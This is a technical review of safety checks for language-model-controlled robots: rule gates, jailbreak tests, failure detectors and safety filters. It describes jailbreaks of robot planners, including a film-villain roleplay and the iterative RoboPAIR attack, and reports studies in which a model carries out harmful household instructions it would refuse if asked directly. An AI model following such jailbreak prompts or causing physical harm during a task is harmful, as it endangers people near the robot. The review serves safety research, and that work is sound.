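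Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list in full. For example, a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, and a person with a nut allergy shouldn't get peanuts. Whether an action is appropriate can also depend on the setting. A demolition robot may grasp a chainsaw to cut through a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should not.

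A semantic gate checks for such hazards before the arm moves. It applies a set of rules to the instruction, or to a written plan if the controller produces one, together with a description of the scene. If one rule forbids leaving sharp objects within a child's reach, the gate rejects "put the knife in the toy basket" and accepts "put the knife on the cutting board". "Put the knife away" could mean either, so the gate should send it back and have the robot ask which place the person means. Asking takes a few seconds, but that delay is acceptable while the arm is still at rest.

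### Turning written rules into logic

A language model can interpret rules like these, but a user may be able to persuade it to ignore them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a gate that keeps the user's words away from the model that interprets the rules. The researchers built it for a small wheeled robot. A planner based on GPT-4o writes the robot's plan as a list of commands, such as driving to a region or inspecting an object. The robot also keeps a map that labels regions, objects and people.

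RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a separate language model reads the safety rules, the robot's list of commands and the current map, and works out step by step what each rule forbids in this particular place. It writes the result in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. One such rule is

$$G(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region\_1}))$$

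where $G$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never drive to region 1. The model might write this because the map shows a construction area there. The operator $F$, "eventually", can express a different kind of rule, for example that a robot which drives to an emergency exit must later move away from it.

The second stage is an ordinary program that converts the formula into a finite-state machine and feeds it the plan one command at a time. A forbidden command puts the machine in a failing state, which it cannot leave if the rule is a "never" rule. The plan passes if the machine ends in an acceptable state. The algorithm Ravichandran and colleagues published either passes the whole plan or returns the safety formula in its place, although they describe this stage as preserving as much of the plan as possible.

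*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already used temporal logic to constrain robots controlled by language models. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, people had to list the constraints by hand in such systems, whereas RoboGuard derives them from three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

The RoboGuard tests used 70 harmful requests, with ten wordings for each of seven behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Each request was run in three simulated environments. Some requests were direct, and others used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. One jailbreak described the robot as playing the villain in a film. Another, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to keep rewriting the request until the planner complies.

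| How the user asked | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Film-villain story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, developed against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the gate's decisions | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map as well | not applicable | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the gate's rules and formulas | not applicable | 3.8% |
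| RoboPAIR, with access to all of these | not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed every harmless task. On the real robot, RoboPAIR attacks succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. With so few attempts, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be several percent.

The second stage is proven to block every plan that violates the formula. The remaining failures therefore come from the first stage, when the language model writes the wrong formula, for instance because it doesn't recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, and adding more randomness to its output raised it to 25.7%. Because the planner and the gate both use GPT-4o, RoboGuard protects much less against gaps in the model's knowledge than against manipulation by the user.

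RoboGuard also needs an accurate map and a plan made of named commands. For a robot arm with a "place" command, the knife rule would be easy to write:

$$G(\neg\,\text{place}(\text{knife}, \text{toy\_basket}))$$

A VLA's action chunk has no "place" command to compare with this formula, so a semantic gate has to check the user's instruction instead. In a model like π0.7, the gate could instead check the written subtask, though the arm might not follow it.

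### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Someone also has to write the rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known attempt. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that when an interviewer asked roboticists in 2009 about building these laws into robots, the roboticists replied that nobody could program rules written in English. Today a developer can put English rules in front of a model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call such a rule set a constitution.

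The method generates rules from examples, starting with an ordinary photograph from a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The vision-language model then writes several possible contexts for the scene, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One resulting rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. To find exceptions, a language model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule to fit. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimize harm. Amendments of this kind raised one constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%.

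The ASIMOV benchmark measures this agreement. A model is given a context and an instruction, sometimes with an image, and must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. Some questions come from the generated images, and others from US hospital records of real injuries. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, about half of them with human labels. Agreement was highest, at 84.3%, when the model used a generated constitution rather than a human-written one or none.

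With a score of 84.3%, the model still disagrees with people on about one instruction in six. The score also counts a missed hazard and a needless refusal as equal errors. Their consequences in a kitchen are very different, so a gate's designer would want the two rates separately.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has since used the benchmark's data to further train its embodied-reasoning model, as well as to test it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced an upgraded benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which includes generated videos and questions about physical constraints, and covers rare injuries better than the original. The paper describes semantic reasoning as one layer of safety, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance.

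Sermanet and colleagues also sketch, but did not build, a physically independent "safety brain" that would check each instruction against the constitution before it reached the robot's body. The benchmark therefore shows how well models judge instructions when asked directly, and a robot's control software may never prompt a model for that judgment.

### Asking the model before it acts

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested this difference in October 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra is a general-purpose model, but here it did the job of a VLA. It received two camera images, the joint positions and an instruction, and returned the next joint targets for a low-cost SO-101 arm. It could also declare the task done or give up. The unmodified control software, Inspect Robots, instructed Astra to work towards the user's goal and allowed giving up only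 for goals Astra could not achieve. The software also limited movements that were too fast or out of bounds.

The three instructions were to put vitamins in the kids' snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's food platter and a knife in the toy basket. The vitamins were unlabelled tablets that a child might mistake for sweets, and chocolate is poisonous to cats. Each scene also contained a safe alternative, such as a cutting board for the knife. Grover ran each task five times.

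Astra attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials. It completed the harm in four (27%): three times with the vitamins, once with the chocolate and never with the knife. In the other 11, it gave up because it had trouble with the manipulation, not because of the danger. A more capable arm would probably have caused the harm more often.

Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Astra declined all 15 hazardous instructions and agreed to all 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on the cutting board. It gave the same answers without the images. If the control software had asked this question first and stopped on a "no", it would have prevented all four completed harms. The check would have added one model call to each trial, which averaged about 31 calls.

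Neither lack of knowledge nor lack of computing effort can explain the result. Astra used a median of 35 reasoning tokens before its first movement and 39 when answering the question from text alone. The reasoning differed in content. In 464 calls during the robot trials, the available reasoning and notes mentioned the harm three times, and two of those three trials still ended with the harm completed. Of 44 cautious sentences, 42 concerned the arm's own movement, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. Grover suggests that the control loop frames each call as a step towards the goal and never prompts the model to consider whether to pursue it. He did not vary the loop to test this, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

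In RoboGuard's tests, by contrast, the GPT-4o planner refused nearly all direct requests even without a gate. Those requests were openly malicious, while Grover's sound like tidying up, but the innocent wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by Sun and colleagues that Grover cites, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions on real hardware and carried out 60%, including stabbing a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts. The GPT-4o planner wrote out a plan for the whole task, whereas Astra in Grover's loop chose one movement at a time. The models also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

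With only 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score is 80% to 100%, so the check might still miss up to one hazard in five, and its false-alarm rate could be just as high. Even these estimates may be too optimistic for other tasks, because the trials repeat only three instructions, all involving well-known dangers that the wording makes fairly obvious. A request to put an unmarked bottle on a low shelf would be a harder test. Grover also ran the check on recorded images rather than in a live control loop, and did not try the simpler remedy of adding a safety reminder to the control prompt.

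The check is not independent, because it uses the same model that controls the arm. If Astra failed to identify chocolate as harmful to cats, it would approve the instruction and move the chocolate. The user's words also go directly into the safety question, so a jailbreak could affect both outputs. Grover did not test adversarial wording. Separating the user from the model that interprets the rules, as RoboGuard does, would help. The check is still worth having while developers build something more independent, because it takes one call and needs no new hardware.

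### What can go wrong after approval

Approving an instruction does little to ensure that the movement that follows is safe. "Put the knife on the cutting board" is harmless as worded, and a good semantic gate should accept it, but the arm may then swing the blade past the hand of someone at the table. To detect that danger, the monitor needs a geometric check on the planned path or a check closer to the motors.

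The scene can also change after the gate approves a plan. When a user told RoboGuard's robot to find and collide with a person, the map at first showed nobody, so the gate allowed the robot to explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a new rule and blocked the approach. This worked because the gate ran again as the map and the plan changed; a single check at the start would have left the first approval in place.

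Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, measured this weakness in simulation. Filters modelled on RoboGuard and other systems blocked forbidden actions before execution about as well as the researchers' own framework. The framework also monitored execution and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during it, while the filters detected none. The researchers had set up the filters to check only before execution, so the zero should not count as a result for the real RoboGuard. The framework's detection rate suggests that even continuous monitoring of this kind may miss more than a third of such violations.

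The time limit applies again if the monitor also checks during the movement. In the cup example, if a vision-language model takes a second to report the reaching hand, the report comes about 0.8 seconds after the hand has arrived.

### Adjusting clearance to the age of a verdict

A robot can still use a late verdict if it relies on that verdict less as time passes. In experiments described in a preprint posted in August 2026, a small robot arm carried an object across a table under a fixed camera. A fast program located anything that entered the workspace, while a vision-language model in the background reported whether it could detect a human hand. The arm's clearance depended on both the model's verdict and how old that verdict was.

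The arm had to keep a distance $r$ from the centre of the intruding object:

$$r = r_0 + p\,\Delta$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the intruder is a person, and $\Delta$ is the extra distance owed to a person, 48 millimetres on the real arm. The term $r_0$ covers the intruder's size, a small mechanical clearance, an allowance for reaction time and a fixed buffer. Between verdicts, $p$ drifts towards a cautious default $p_0$:

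$$p(\tau) = p_0 + (p_{\text{new}} - p_0)\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the age of the verdict, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability just after it arrived and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it loses influence.

Suppose the default is 0.8, a fresh "no hand" verdict lowers $p$ to 0.05, and $\lambda$ is 1 per second. The extra distance is about 2 millimetres at first, 25 after one second and 37 after three. Another "no hand" verdict shrinks the distance again, so the arm can pass close to a box. If no verdict comes, $p$ eventually rises above a threshold and the arm stops.

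The preprint compares this with two simpler rules. Always assuming that the intruder is a person is safe, but in simulation the arm never delivered its object when a harmless box stayed in the way. Trusting the latest verdict until the next one arrives let the arm deliver the object past the box, but sometimes sent it into a hand that had just appeared. The age-dependent rule delivered the object and avoided the hands in those runs, partly because it had a fixed buffer that the other rules lacked. In a harder scenario, where an apparent object turned out to be a person between verdicts, the age-dependent rule was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither had a buffer, but the difference disappeared when both had the same one.

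The real arm was tested in too few runs to show which rule is better. With the age-dependent rule, the arm kept a positive clearance in all three runs and delivered the object in two. When it trusted the latest verdict, it delivered the object in all six runs, but in one the tool ended up inside the detected outline of the box. This happened because the system briefly failed to detect the box and the smaller clearance was not enough to compensate, so the run is weak evidence about the effect of old verdicts.

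The software also has faults that weaken its protection. It starts counting a verdict's age when the model finishes, not when the camera takes the picture, so every verdict is older than its recorded age. If the model returns an unreadable answer, the program treats it as "no hand". The preprint includes a proof that the arm keeps its distance under certain conditions, but the real arm had a buffer of 12 millimetres and would have needed 46 to meet those conditions in the worst case.

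The model has only half a billion parameters and takes less than half a second per image when it runs alone, but it could not reliably answer a general question about safety, so the researchers asked it to count human hands instead. It answered correctly on all 20 test images, although they had used the same images to choose the question. A hand count helps determine how much room the arm should leave, but it would miss dangers when no hands are in view, such as the arm lowering a knife into an unattended toy basket.

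## Detecting failure from the network's internal signals and its action pattern

After a gate approves "pick up the cup", the gripper may still miss the cup, drop it or freeze halfway. A monitor can look for signs of such failures in the VLA's activations or in the actions it outputs. Neither has labels for objects such as a cup or a hand, so developers record many runs, note which ones failed, and look for statistical patterns that separate the failures from the successes.

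### How SAFE reads activations

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) started from a plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, during simulated tasks. Activations from failed runs clustered in one region of the plot, even when the tasks differed. In one run, the activations moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

Their detector, also called SAFE, works in three steps:

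1. Each time the VLA produces an action chunk, SAFE copies the activations of the last layer, just before the network turns them into action tokens or, in a flow-matching model, into a velocity. It then reduces them to a single vector $e_t$, for example by averaging.
2. A small two-layer network $g$ converts this vector into a number, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

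$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

3. If the score rises above a threshold, which can change during the run, SAFE raises an alarm.

To train $g$, the researchers ran the VLA on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They did not need to mark when a run went wrong. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both versions add less than a millisecond to each VLA call.

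### How well SAFE ranks failures

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

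*SAFE* reports that, in simulation, its version with the running total had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks used in training and 0.78 on new ones. Token probabilities, which need no trained detector, reached only 0.55 to 0.62 on new tasks. The alternative with the best average, 0.74, compared current activations with stored ones from earlier runs.

Detecting failures was harder on a real robot. Gu and colleagues ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate. The AUROC was 0.87 on training tasks. It fell to 0.64 on the three tasks held out each time, so a failure scored higher than a success in only 64% of pairs. No other method they tested on the robot did better. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Developers choose VLAs largely because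 these models can attempt new tasks, so the lower figure is more relevant.

### Setting the alarm threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two failures but also stops one of the three successful runs. An alarm during a run that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs with at least one.

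Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the threshold so that this rate stays below a set limit. Suppose a developer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the top score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold. SAFE uses a variant called functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold varies over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that, with this method, the false-alarm rate over whole runs is at most the chosen level $\alpha$, provided that the new run and the runs used to set the threshold are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that swapping the runs would not change how likely their scores are.

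The guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

It also fails when the new task differs from the calibration tasks. When Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, the false-alarm rate was higher than intended in three of the five test sets. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a SAFE-style detector for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. The target was 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

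Other studies report better results. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares detectors on several VLAs in simulation and reports a median false-alarm rate of 9.7%, close to the intended level. *OGAM* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks how the network's attention shifts between objects such as the gripper and the target. In tests on four VLAs, with instructions reworded to make them fail more often, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failing runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. The paper adds that these observed rates do not establish a bound.

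### Why good ranking does not make a usable alarm

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) measured both ranking and warnings for the same detector. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, on one layer's activations to recognize whether a step came shortly before a failure.

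On failed runs with the black rectangle, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. But the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognized familiar situations. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.689 on failed runs with camera jitter, where the camera image was shifted instead. These scores measure how well the probe ranks single steps, whereas SAFE's measure how well it ranks whole runs, so the two are not directly comparable. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports both kinds of score for another detector.

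Mahato and Ren also set a warning threshold so that 95% of steps in clean runs (those with an unaltered image) fell below it. The probe then gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean run, each of which replaced the robot's action with a dummy action. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 clean runs in the main experiment. They used the same runs to set the threshold and count the warnings, so the rate on new runs could differ.

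A monitor that is right about nearly every step can still give frequent false warnings, because a run has so many steps. If it wrongly flags 1% of the steps in a 300-step run, it produces three false warnings on average. If the errors are independent, only 5% of runs finish without one.

A monitor can also get a high AUROC just from how long runs last. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failed runs continued until the time limit, while successful runs ended earlier. Counting steps therefore gave an AUROC of 1.000, although a step counter detects nothing about the robot. To avoid this problem, Gu and colleagues had compared scores at the same time step for all runs of a task. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied a similar correction to a monitor that checks how long the gripper has gone without moving at least a centimetre, its AUROC dropped from 0.979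 to 0.637.

They also calculated how many false alarms would cancel a detector's benefit if every alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. In one test, OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of its runs. If a reset counts as 1 unit and a typical successful run as 0.1, a failed run that continues to the time limit wastes about 0.23. Over 1,000 runs, a perfect detector that stopped all 137 failures immediately would save about 31 units. Each false alarm adds about 1.24 units, for the reset and the new attempt minus the time saved on the interrupted run. Twenty-five false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 2.9%, would therefore cancel the benefit. Across the two VLAs in the main tests, this break-even rate was between 2.0% and 3.3%, while the monitor that watched for a motionless gripper had a false-alarm rate of about 7% on both.

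This calculation includes only time. If a failed run could break equipment or injure someone, a far higher false-alarm rate would be worth accepting.

### Watching only the actions

SafeContract, the software Gupta used to measure speed violations, computes several statistics from the commands alone, without access to the network. These include the direction reversal rate, which is how often a commanded movement changes direction, and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Gupta tested three controllers, all much smaller than π0.7. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned set of discrete tokens, and Diffusion Policy refines noise into continuous movements. Both pushed a T-shaped block in simulation. Gupta tested the third, ACT, on the two-armed cube task.

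The table gives the AUROC with which each statistic predicted task failure.

| Signal | VQ-BeT (discrete) | Diffusion Policy (continuous) | ACT (continuous chunks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Direction reversals predicted failure much better than speed violations in all three controllers. A robot that keeps changing direction is probably not making progress, whereas a fast movement may be part of a successful attempt. With Diffusion Policy, runs with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed.

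Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT. Gupta's explanation is that switching between discrete tokens makes the movement jump, while diffusion smooths out such jumps. He concludes that no single monitor works for every architecture and that developers should match the monitor to the controller.

His own table supports a narrower conclusion, that the value of the additional signals, especially jerk, depends on the architecture. Direction reversals were the best signal for every controller he tested, though they were weaker for Diffusion Policy. He did not test OpenVLA or π0. ACT performed a different task from the other two controllers, so its results may reflect the task as well as the architecture.

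Gupta also computed each statistic over a complete run. The 0.93 for VQ-BeT therefore measures how well reversals identify a failed run after it ends, but a live monitor would have to decide from the first part of the run.

### Comparing internal and output signals

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on real robots, using π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA on six tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each task and model. Its internal detector measures how far the last-layer activations are from those the training data produce. The detector needs no failed runs, but it needs the data used to fine-tune the VLA.

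The output detector uses the part of each action chunk that the robot discards. If a chunk covers one second and the robot executes half of it, the unused half overlaps in time with the start of the next chunk. The two usually agree when a task is going well, but they diverge when the VLA keeps changing its plan.

The output detector was generally more accurate, but the internal one often warned earlier. On a block task with π0.5, the output detector scored 0.95 and the internal one 0.73, where 1 means catching every failure with no false alarms. The internal detector did better when the robot kept repeating a failed movement, because successive chunks then match and the output detector can miss the failure. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either detector does. The combination adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per chunk. It can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores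 its instruction.

The output detector is slower partly by design. A single disagreement between chunks may be a sensible change of plan, so the detector averages over time and gives each new comparison a weight of 10%. After a lasting disagreement begins, the average takes about seven chunks to move halfway to its new level, or about 3.5 seconds with a new chunk every half second.

Internal signals can provide a warning much sooner. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first time step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. This warning is useful for deciding whether to begin, but it doesn't identify an error in the movement.

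An internal detector is also specific to one version of the network. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two copies of the same VLA design that had learned to control different robots, because the copies' activations were not comparable. Activations from before and after a VLA is retrained may not be comparable either. Refitting SAFE typically takes less than a minute of computing, but the developer must first collect new successful and failed runs. Customers without access to the activations can use only output signals.

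Neither detector is independent in the sense that Simplex requires. If the VLA's activations do not respond to a hand beside the cup, neither the detector that reads the activations nor the one that reads the action chunks can detect the hand. Both can still detect erratic behavior by the robot.

### Task failure and physical harm

Nearly all of these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. A robot can fail harmlessly, for example by closing its gripper on empty air beside a cup. It can also knock a person's wrist aside and still complete the task by picking up the cup.

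This difference comes from the detector's training labels. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the arm often completed its task despite hitting an obstacle. SAFE's labelling rule would count those runs as successes, so training would lower the failure score even during the collision. The rule would also count placing a knife in the toy basket as a success, because that was the instruction.

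The distinction also applies to Gupta's result on speed limits. He calls it a strong negative result about the most common safety mechanism for VLAs, and it is a good reason not to use speed violations to predict task failure. But a speed limit can reduce the force of a collision even if violations of it don't predict failure. When SafeContract enforced its limits, none of the three controllers had a statistically significant drop in success rate. ACT's success rate fell from 62% to 56%, and with 50 runs per condition the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

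An alarm also gives little information about what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe for classifying failures by type. On real-robot tasks included in its training, its accuracy was at most 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. On new tasks, its accuracy was at most 21.7%. On a new task, a monitor like this cannot reliably distinguish a dropped cup from a more dangerous failure.

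In principle, developers could train a detector on harm by labelling each run with the contact force or the smallest distance to a person. They would need many dangerous runs, which they could collect only in simulation or with dummies. The detector would also have to react much faster. A 3.5-second delay is acceptable when a robot keeps missing a cup, but a person can put a hand in the robot's way much sooner than that. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their failure predictions alone when robots work around people.

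## Predicting what a proposed action would do

The detectors above mostly react to a run that is already going wrong. A verifier estimates what the VLA's proposed action chunk would lead to before the robot moves. The robot runs the chunk if the estimate is good; otherwise, the software can draw another sample from the VLA or switch to a fallback. In the cup example, while the arm is still well away from the cup and the person's hand, a verifier could reject a chunk that would knock the cup into the hand.

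A network can score the proposed action chunk directly, or a world model can predict the resulting scene for another network to score. Neither approach needs the VLA to produce an object list or a planned path.

### Scoring a chunk before it runs

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, present a network that scores each chunk of five actions before execution. They needed more than a million labelled chunks, too many to label by hand, so they took the labels from reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises simulated tasks by trial and error. This kind of training also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from a given situation. The label for a chunk starts from its advantage, which measures how much the chunk improved the robot's prospects:

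$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^5 H\, C(x_{\text{after}}) - C(x_{\text{before}})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at each step, $C$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 per step. $H$ is 0 if the arm collides or drops something during the chunk, and 1 otherwise. With no reward along the way, a chunk that raises the critic's estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 has an advantage of about 0.07. If the arm drops the cup, the advantage is −0.6.

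Some bad movements cause a collision only later, so a chunk also receives a penalty if it ends within the 20 steps before a failure. The penalty is 1 just before the failure and 0.37 three steps earlier. After rescaling the result for each task, the researchers labelled every chunk above a threshold as valid and the rest as invalid. An invalid chunk may therefore be dangerous or just waste time.

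The verifier feeds the instruction, the images, the robot's measured state and the proposed chunk into a large pretrained network with fixed parameters. It averages the network's activations separately for each type of input and passes the four averages to two small output branches. One estimates the probability that the chunk is valid, and the other estimates the chunk's advantage. If the probability is at least 0.275, the robot runs the chunk. Otherwise the VLA generates another, up to a limit of five.

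On a test set of about 100,000 chunks, the verifier passed 2% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. If only about 5% of chunks were invalid, as in the original training data, roughly half of the chunks it rejected would be valid.

Sun and colleagues then used the verifier to screen actions proposed by a VLA called RynnVLA-002 on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 10,000 runs per set. Average success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several samples brought no consistent gain, so the extra sampling alone does not explain the improvement. The VLA was weak, succeeding in only 1% of runs on one set, but the verifier also raised success from 86.5% to 90.7% on six tasks where the VLA did well. The paper reports no collision rates for these runs, so it is unclear whether the verifier reduced collisions.

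When the verifier rejects all five samples, the robot still runs the one with the highest predicted advantage. The researchers call this a safe fallback, even though the verifier has just judged that movement invalid, and the arm will hit the person's hand if every sample would. When the same verifier screens chunks for a world model instead of a robot, the software can abandon the imagined run if the best sample still looks too risky. The verifier also ignores the first 20 steps of every run, to save computing time and avoid blocking preparatory movements.

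Each check takes 184 milliseconds on average, during which a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 9 centimetres. With resampling, average computing time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a person reaching for the cup would get to it before the computation finished.

### Whether failure is still avoidable

If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets will spill whatever the robot does next, even if none have fallen yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for such cases. The filter is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for computing the states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure. The classical method needs equations of motion, and nobody has usable ones for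 a bag of sweets, so the filter uses a trained world model instead.

The resulting latent safety filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder converts the camera images into a latent state $z$, an array of numbers that summarizes the scene.
2. A transition model predicts the next latent state $z'$ for a given action $a$.
3. A failure classifier outputs a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the scene shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.
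4. A value function $V(z)$ estimates the lowest margin the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it always acts as safely as it can.

The value function follows from the other three:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Suppose the bag can be at rest on the table, tipping, or spilled. At rest, it has a margin of 1, and the robot can leave it there or yank it. Yanking it leads to the tipping state, where nothing has fallen out yet and the margin is 0.5. Every action from there leads to the spilled state, which is permanent and has a margin of −1.

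$$V(\text{spilled}) = -1$$
$$V(\text{tipping}) = \min\{0.5,\ -1\} = -1$$
$$V(\text{resting}) = \min\{1,\ \max(1, -1)\} = 1$$

The failure classifier alone would approve the yank, because the tipping state still has a positive margin. The value function rejects it.

In the last line, the value of the resting state depends on itself, since the robot can leave the bag where it is. Any number from −1 to 1 would satisfy the equation. Starting from $V = \ell$ everywhere and applying the rule repeatedly gives 1, the right answer. Nakamura and colleagues add a discount that mixes a little of $\ell(z)$ into each update. The equation then has only one solution, which reinforcement learning can approximate for latent states with hundreds of numbers or more.

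While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state after each proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise a learned fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. This is the recoverability test from Simplex, except that the dynamics model and the fallback are learned and unverified.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded sequence, the value function responded at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the failure classifier responded at step 28, when they had fallen.

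The test on a real arm used an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately bad policy, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter.

The researchers then tested the filter on new kinds of bags. It prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but failed with two kinds of M&M's. They suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves, and the M&M's bags were stiffer. They say the filter has no formal guarantees, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

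Averaging can also hide a risk to people near the robot. If the world model predicts several outcomes for an action, the recursion uses their average value. Suppose a person's hand stays still in nine out of ten predictions, with a value of 1, and moves into the arm's path in the tenth, with a value of −1. The average is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.3 in the Skittles test, so the filter could approve an action with a one in ten chance of a collision. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a developer could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

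### Rules given in words

A latent safety filter normally needs a new value function for each new rule, so one trained to prevent spills doesn't cover knives. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that accepts a rule as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle". Its critic estimates the value of taking a given action in a given scene under a given rule, without a learned transition model. The critic learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator, using the same recursion. Its input is the average of the activations that π0.5 produces from the images, the rule and the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

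If the critic rejects an action, the filter generates at least 100 alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original. The table shows the results with camera images, in 50 simulated scenes per task. Simple hand-written controllers proposed the actions without accounting for the rules.

| Task | Task success, without and with the filter | Rule-keeping, without and with the filter | Steps overridden |
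|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: move a block past forbidden objects | 100% → 40% | Collisions: 76% → 46% | 18% |
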